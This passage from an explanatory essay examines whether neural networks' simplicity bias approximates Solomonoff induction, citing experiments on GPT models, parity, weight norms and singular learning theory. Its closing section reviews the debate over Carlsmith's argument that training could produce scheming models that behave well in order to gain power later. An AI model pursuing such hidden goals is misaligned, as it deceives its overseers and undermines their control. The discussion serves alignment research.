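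The average probability of sequences fell exponentially with their complexity. The paper describes this as "not far from the Solomonoff prior". The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than the smallest did. All the models also became more confident when given more of a sequence.

GPT-3's preference for simple sequences may reflect how common sequences such as the even numbers and the squares are in its training text. The better performance of larger models fits that explanation too. The complexity measure is also narrow, because expression trees have no loops or memory and so are not a universal language. The prime numbers, for example, have a short program but no short expression tree. It is also unclear whether the exponential decline matches Solomonoff's rate, since the length of a tree's code may be a poor guide to program length.

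To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data, Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-2 with random weights. They generated a million binary strings of length ten, drawing new weights for each string. They defined a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Low-complexity strings appeared more often than expected by chance. The untrained networks also predicted the next symbol with better than 50% accuracy when the full string was simple. Their accuracy averaged over all 1,024 strings is exactly 50%, as Wolpert's theorem requires.

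The effect almost disappears in longer strings. Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 strings of 100 symbols from each source and compared the average complexities:

| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.34 |

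The difference between untrained GPT-2 and uniformly random strings is highly statistically significant but only 0.4%. The average block length would fall by the same amount if one string in 270 were a single repeated symbol and the rest were random. Roughly 2^k strings have a shortest block of length k, so a prior that halved a string's probability with each extra symbol in its block would give every block length about the same total probability, and the average would be near 50. Untrained GPT-2 is far from that, and the models come close only after training on human text.

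Repetition is also a very limited kind of simplicity. If random weights merely make a network favor one of the two symbols, it will produce constant strings more often than chance but won't prefer 0101010101 to an irregular string with five 1s. This would be the same kind of low-entropy bias that Mingard and colleagues proved for the perceptron in 2019. Goldblum and colleagues describe several of their experiments as proofs of concept, and for untrained language models the evidence supports at most a slight preference for repetition.

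### When a preference for simplicity hurts

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied what networks do when several features predict the label equally well. It counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary using that feature alone needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. In one dataset, a single threshold on one feature separated the classes. Each of the other 49 features also determined the label, but the classes alternated along it in five bands.

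The trained networks used only the simple feature. Their performance fell to chance when Shah and colleagues shuffled that feature's values among the test examples, but did not change when they shuffled all the complex features at once. The same happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digits and did not use the photographs, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. Such a network will fail wherever the simple feature no longer predicts the label.

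A preference for simple features can also reduce accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, so that a classifier using it alone could get only 95% right. The other features, now with seven bands, still predicted perfectly. Networks trained on only the complex features classified every test example correctly. When the noisy simple feature was added, networks relied on it alone and scored about 95%, whatever the training settings. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they must have memorized many of the exceptions.

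These are artificial datasets, built to separate simple features from complex ones. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for the problem in more than 20 existing datasets. They optimized the activation function for each task. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation, and an outer loop adjusted the activation's shape to improve accuracy on held-out examples. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output varies along straight lines between training examples.

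For image classification, the learned activations were hardly better than ReLU, and some closely resembled a smooth version of it that is already in wide use. On other tasks they were better, and the networks learned more complex functions:

- *Regression.* When a network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, learned activations improved accuracy on the same images.
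- *Tabular data.* On 16 datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees. Learned activations closed the gap, although the best level of complexity varied between datasets.
- *Arithmetic.* On addition modulo 27, networks with learned activations reached high test accuracy about ten times faster. A single activation learned from 22 such tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy across them, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

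The results on tabular data are compatible with the view of Goldblum and colleagues, who attribute good predictions on such data to a simplicity bias. Such a bias can lift a network far above chance and still be too strong for the best result. Accuracy also depends on more than complexity. On one image dataset, Teney and colleagues found that networks with ReLU and networks with learned activations differed in accuracy at the same complexity. They used small fully connected networks, so the gains may not carry over to larger architectures.

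Teney and colleagues also trained activation functions to favor one half of images that combined a digit with a photograph. The networks came to rely more on the chosen half, but with enough further training they went back to using mainly the simple features.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when networks should switch to a complex feature. They compare a network to someone who wants to send the training labels in as few bits as possible. With N examples, the total cost of using a predictor h is

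L(h) + N · D(h),

where L(h) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor and D(h) is the average number of bits needed to encode each label with its help. The description is a one-time cost, but the cost of the labels grows with the data. Suppose a simple feature takes 100 bits to describe and leaves a cost of 0.5 bits per label, while a complex one takes 2,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The complex feature saves 0.4 bits per label, so it pays for its extra 2,000 bits once there are more than 5,000 examples.

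This reasoning makes the results of Shah and colleagues less surprising. If a simple feature and a complex one both predict the labels perfectly, using the complex one never shortens the total description, however much data there is. In the noisy version, the simple feature leaves 10% of the labels undetermined, so specifying them takes 0.1 bits per example. Using the complex feature then shortens the total description only if the number of examples is more than ten times the number of extra bits needed to describe that feature. A training set could be large enough for a network to learn the complex feature when it is the only one available, but still too small to favor it over the simple one.

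Marty and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits. Networks had to decide whether a digit was above or below 5, and the digit's color and a small added watermark were both correlated with the answer. Color was the simplest clue, and the watermarks were the hardest to learn because the network had to memorize a set of arbitrary patterns. As the training set grew, networks switched from relying on color to relying on the digit's shape in one version of the task, and from shape to the watermarks in another. Across different levels of noise and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

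More data can therefore make a network more or less reliable. More data helped when it led the networks to rely on shape instead of color. When it led them to rely on watermarks instead of shape, they predicted better on similar data but depended on a clue that might be missing elsewhere.

To estimate L(h), Marty and colleagues trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature predicted the label, and added up the extra loss before the networks had learned it. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples. The high correlation is good evidence that networks trade off a feature's accuracy against how quickly they can learn it, but it doesn't show whether the features they learn quickly also have short programs.

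## How close the bias comes to Solomonoff induction

Proponents word the comparison cautiously. In a 2025 passage that Sterkenburg quotes, Mingard and colleagues point to "an interesting qualitative similarity" between Solomonoff induction and a simplicity-biased network. Both include every hypothesis in principle, and both give exponentially more weight to simpler ones. Goldblum and colleagues call GPT-3's curve "not far from" Solomonoff's. These statements concern the shape of a prior, but Solomonoff induction became an ideal because of a guarantee about its predictions.

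### The guarantee

The limit on Solomonoff induction's total error applies when the data come from a computable source. A related guarantee holds for every sequence, because the method is in effect a weighted average of all computable predictors, each with a positive weight. If a predictor's loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave that bit, the average's total loss exceeds any computable predictor's by at most −log₂ of that predictor's starting weight. For a predictor with a starting weight of 2^(−1000), the excess is at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence.

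No predictor that a computer can run, including any approximation to Solomonoff induction, has this guarantee. The proof goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. For any computable predictor, we can build a computable sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step, so its total loss grows without limit, while the total loss of Solomonoff's method on the same sequence stays below a fixed limit. A neural network with its training procedure is a computable predictor, so every network has such a sequence. These sequences are contrived, though, and may never turn up in practice.

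Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for simplicity is what makes Solomonoff induction reliable. The proof of its reliability requires only that every computable hypothesis has some positive weight, so the weights need not favor short programs. A network with an exponential preference for simple functions would therefore share a feature that the proof does not use. The weights still matter for finite data, because they limit how much the method can lose before it catches up with a good predictor.

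### The choice of language

Sterkenburg argues that every computable method approximates Solomonoff induction as well as a finite system can, so defending neural networks on this ground would not set them apart. For any such method, someone can design a universal programming language in which that method is the only program that runs within chosen limits on computation. Any prior also counts as a simplicity preference in some language, since a code can give the most probable functions the shortest codewords.

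The best reply is that researchers did not tailor the language to the networks. Lempel-Ziv complexity comes from data compression, and other standard measures gave similar plots. There is no reason to expect an arbitrary prior to match all of them. Sterkenburg accepts that the match is interesting and possibly significant, but regards it as the discovery of one particular bias and thinks researchers must still find out which data suit it. In a footnote, Sterkenburg wonders whether the references to Solomonoff are just "decorative prose", a phrase credited to a 2025 paper by Keinath-Esmail and Louis. Louis also co-wrote the main papers on simplicity bias in networks.

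The measures also disagree about some functions. Mingard compares output strings that repeat the block 1001 with strings that repeat 01001. Both have low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The function for 1001 depends on only two inputs, so its formula stays the same size as inputs are added. The formula for 01001 keeps growing, because a block of five does not line up with the halves and quarters into which the inputs divide the string.

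Mingard then studied a two-layer network whose first-layer weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit detects one combination of input values, and the network outputs 1 if any unit detects its combination and 0 otherwise, or the reverse. It therefore computes a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs. In 10^8 random draws with four inputs, a function's frequency followed the length of its shortest DNF closely and its Lempel-Ziv complexity much more loosely. Agreement among measures supports a general preference for regular functions, but it does not show that the bias follows K in particular.

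Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, answer the objection about language differently. They agree that simplicity has no absolute meaning and ask of Goldblum and colleagues' account, "low complexity relative to what, and why". They propose giving the universal computer access to everything the learner already knows, including existing software and data. A program then counts as short if it is easy to reach from that knowledge. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its code contains further information about the data. For example, a program containing the test answers could win, but nobody could write it without already having those answers.

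This is a good argument for choosing one language over another, but it does not bring networks any closer to Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable and assumes unlimited time to run programs. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence that current AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction as preliminary.

### Parity

Parity, the function that returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, has a short program but no short DNF. The program goes through the inputs and flips a stored bit whenever it meets a 1, which takes the same few instructions for any number of inputs. In a DNF, each AND must specify every input, because changing any one of them changes the answer, so each AND covers only one combination. With seven inputs, this takes 64 ANDs of seven literals each, or 448 literals, although the function's complete table of outputs has only 128 bits.

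In Mingard's discrete network, parity is far less likely than it would be if every function had the same probability. With four inputs, its probability is about 2 × 10^(−11), compared with an average of 1.5 × 10^(−5) over all 65,536 functions. The same calculation for seven inputs gives about 2 × 10^(−125), compared with an average of 3 × 10^(−39). The universal prior instead makes parity more likely than average, at least once there are enough inputs for the choice of language not to matter.

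Training did not overcome this. Mingard sampled networks from the posterior after showing them up to 96 of the 128 input combinations. The networks eventually learned the parity of up to four of the seven inputs, but never beat chance on the parity of six or seven. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped only with the simpler parities.

On the parity of all seven inputs, more data lowered accuracy. Mingard explains this with a four-input example, where the parity outputs in order are 0110100110010110. If a learner sees the first eight, the shortest formula that fits is the parity of the last three inputs, because the first input is 0 in all eight cases. That formula outputs 01101001 again for the other eight, and every one is wrong.

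The match between formula length and network size is exact only for the discrete network. An ordinary ReLU network can compute parity with about as many hidden units as inputs, by summing the inputs and making the output alternate as the sum rises. So its difficulty with parity must come from how rarely random weights produce this arrangement, or from training. Mingard cites experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues in which transformers, the type of network behind language models, also easily learned functions that depend on only a few inputs and struggled with parity.

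Fixed depth also limits how closely networks can match Solomonoff induction. An ordinary network applies each layer once, so it takes the same number of steps on every input, while a short program can loop any number of times. The universal prior ignores running time, so it can give a high probability to functions that no network of reasonable size and fixed depth can compute. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) notes that networks become universal computers if they apply the same layers repeatedly and have unlimited memory. Letting a language model write out intermediate steps has the same effect.

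### Weights and program length

For looped networks, Musat proves a direct link between the size of the weights and Kolmogorov complexity. The proof uses a transformer that applies one block repeatedly to a growing workspace, with every weight a multiple of a fixed precision δ. Among all such networks that compute a function f, the smallest weight norm satisfies

min ‖θ‖ᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

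where ‖θ‖ᵖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to a power p of at least 1, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. With p = 2, the left side is the quantity that weight decay usually penalizes.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A network with N nonzero weights takes about N log₂ N bits to describe, most of which record the weights' positions. To convert a program into a network, Musat stores the program in the positions of the nonzero weights in a large matrix, and the looped network reads the program out and runs it. Setting N log₂ N equal to K gives N of about K / log₂ K.

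For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000, but it is exact only in the limit, and convergence is slow. The matrix Musat specifies would have about 375,000 nonzero entries at this size, although a larger matrix would need fewer.

Suppose the training objective is the prediction loss plus a penalty on the weight norm. Musat's theorem implies that, in the limit of very complex tasks, the global minimum of this objective compresses the data about as well as the single best hypothesis under a prior proportional to 2^(−K). For a trained network to achieve this, the penalty strength must match the complexity of the task, and training must find the global minimum. Even then, the network would differ from Solomonoff induction, which averages over all hypotheses instead of choosing one.

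The result probably does not extend to the whole prior. Musat considers ever-wider looped networks with weights drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm almost never occur. If it stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce output. Assigning each function a probability that falls exponentially with its smallest norm also fails, because there are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, and K / log₂ K grows too slowly for these probabilities to add up to a finite total. Musat calls these results partial, because networks with an unlimited number of nonzero weights might still produce a reasonable prior over programs.

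The meaning of a small norm also depends on the architecture. In Mingard's discrete network, the smallest norm corresponds to the length of the shortest DNF. Musat cites a result by Jacot that relates the norm of networks with residual connections to the size of the smallest circuit. For the parity of n inputs, the shortest DNF has n · 2^(n−1) literals, the smallest circuit grows in proportion to n, and the shortest program hardly grows. Weight decay can therefore favor simplicity in all three kinds of network but penalize parity by very different amounts.

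### The shape of the prior

Untrained networks often follow Zipf's law, and a prior of 2^(−K) gives roughly the same curve. Mingard makes this precise for the universal prior by counting strings. At most 2^(k+1) − 1 strings have a complexity of k bits or less, because there are no more programs than that. The actual number of strings is close to this limit, because a program can contain the string it prints, plus a few bits to record the string's length. The product of a string's rank and its probability, which is constant under Zipf's law, therefore changes only slowly with K.

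The curve does not show which functions are most probable. If parity and a constant function swapped probabilities, it would be identical. There is also an explanation for why successful learners follow Zipf's law that does not involve programs. Mingard considers priors that fall as 1/rank^α and proves that, when α is below 1, a Bayesian learner keeps making errors however large the problem becomes, even if the functions closest to the target have the highest ranks. When α is above 1, the learner underfits many targets. We would therefore expect a Zipf curve from many good learners, and Mingard notes that the result for the universal prior does not explain the priors of finite networks.

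### Parameter volume and program length

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. It measures the share of parameter space that comes within an error ε of the best achievable fit. As ε shrinks, this share falls roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. Each halving of ε therefore adds about λ bits to the information needed to specify that region of parameter space. In a model without redundant parameters, λ is half the number of parameters, and redundancy can make it much smaller.

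Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect λ to the universal prior. For n independent samples from a fixed source, they prove that

−log M(data) ≤ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

Here L is the average loss of the best parameter setting on the samples, and m is a second constant from the geometry of the model. Doubling the data adds about λ bits to the λ log n term. The proof uses one program that chooses a region of parameter space at random, narrows it step by step, and generates data from it. M sums the contributions of all programs, so it includes the contribution of this one.

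The inequality holds for any computable Bayesian model that meets the theory's conditions, whether or not the model resembles Solomonoff induction. It shows that the universal prior can do nearly as well as a Bayesian neural network. Evidence that networks are close to Solomonoff induction would have to show the reverse, that they do nearly as well as the universal prior.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, sets out both directions. Bushnaq first proves a bound for Bayesian networks in which parameter volume replaces program length. For any parameter setting w and tolerance ε, the total loss over N labels is at most

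C(w, ε) + Nε + the total loss of w itself.

C(w, ε) is −log₂ of the share of parameter space in which the network's predictions match those of w to within ε on every possible input. The bound holds even when new inputs don't resemble the training data, such as when a network trained on outdoor photographs is tested on indoor ones.

Bushnaq then conjectures that a learner using programs with limited time and memory can match a Bayesian network, apart from the extra bits needed to describe the architecture. The converse conjecture is that a network can match any short, fast program with a similar fixed number of extra bits. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for networks in general, and could not prove it even for transformers that write out intermediate steps. Parity is an example of how it can fail. Its probability in Mingard's discrete network is 2 × 10^(−125), which corresponds to 414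 bits. A loss bound that starts at 414 bits is uninformative, because guessing all 128 outputs by coin flips gives a loss of only 128 bits.

Researchers can also train a network to imitate Solomonoff induction. This training is separate from the network's built-in bias. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, Grau-Moya and colleagues did this in 2024 by generating data from random programs with a time limit and training networks to predict it, so the preference for short programs was in the training data. Ebtekar and colleagues add that, because of the no-free-lunch theorems, the data cannot fully explain success on new sequences. They leave open whether networks favor all short programs before training.

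### The dispute over goals

Some AI alignment researchers use similar reasoning to predict which goals training will produce. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines a counting argument. The argument is that many goals could lead a capable model to behave well during training in order to gain power later, while relatively few match what its developers want, so training might be more likely to produce a goal of the first kind. A related argument is that, with so many such goals, some are probably simpler than the intended one. Carlsmith takes the counting argument seriously but suspects that the differences in simplicity are small.

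Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that the same argument would imply that networks cannot generalize, because among functions that fit the training data, those that fail on other data vastly outnumber those that succeed. They also doubted that a trained network contains a distinct goal that one could count.

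Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs or parameter settings instead of functions. With that count, simple functions get most of the weight, and generalization is the expected result. On this view, counting arguments remain valid as long as they compare how many ways there are to implement each kind of goal.

Hubinger's correction fits the evidence on P(f), but it does not settle which goals are more likely. Under the universal prior, a goal is about 32 times as probable as another if its shortest program is five bits shorter, but changing the programming language can easily reverse a difference of that size. A network can also give almost no weight to a function with a very short program, such as parity. The experiments measured P(f) for Boolean functions and image labels, and nobody has made a comparable measurement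 for two goals that lead to the same behavior in training.
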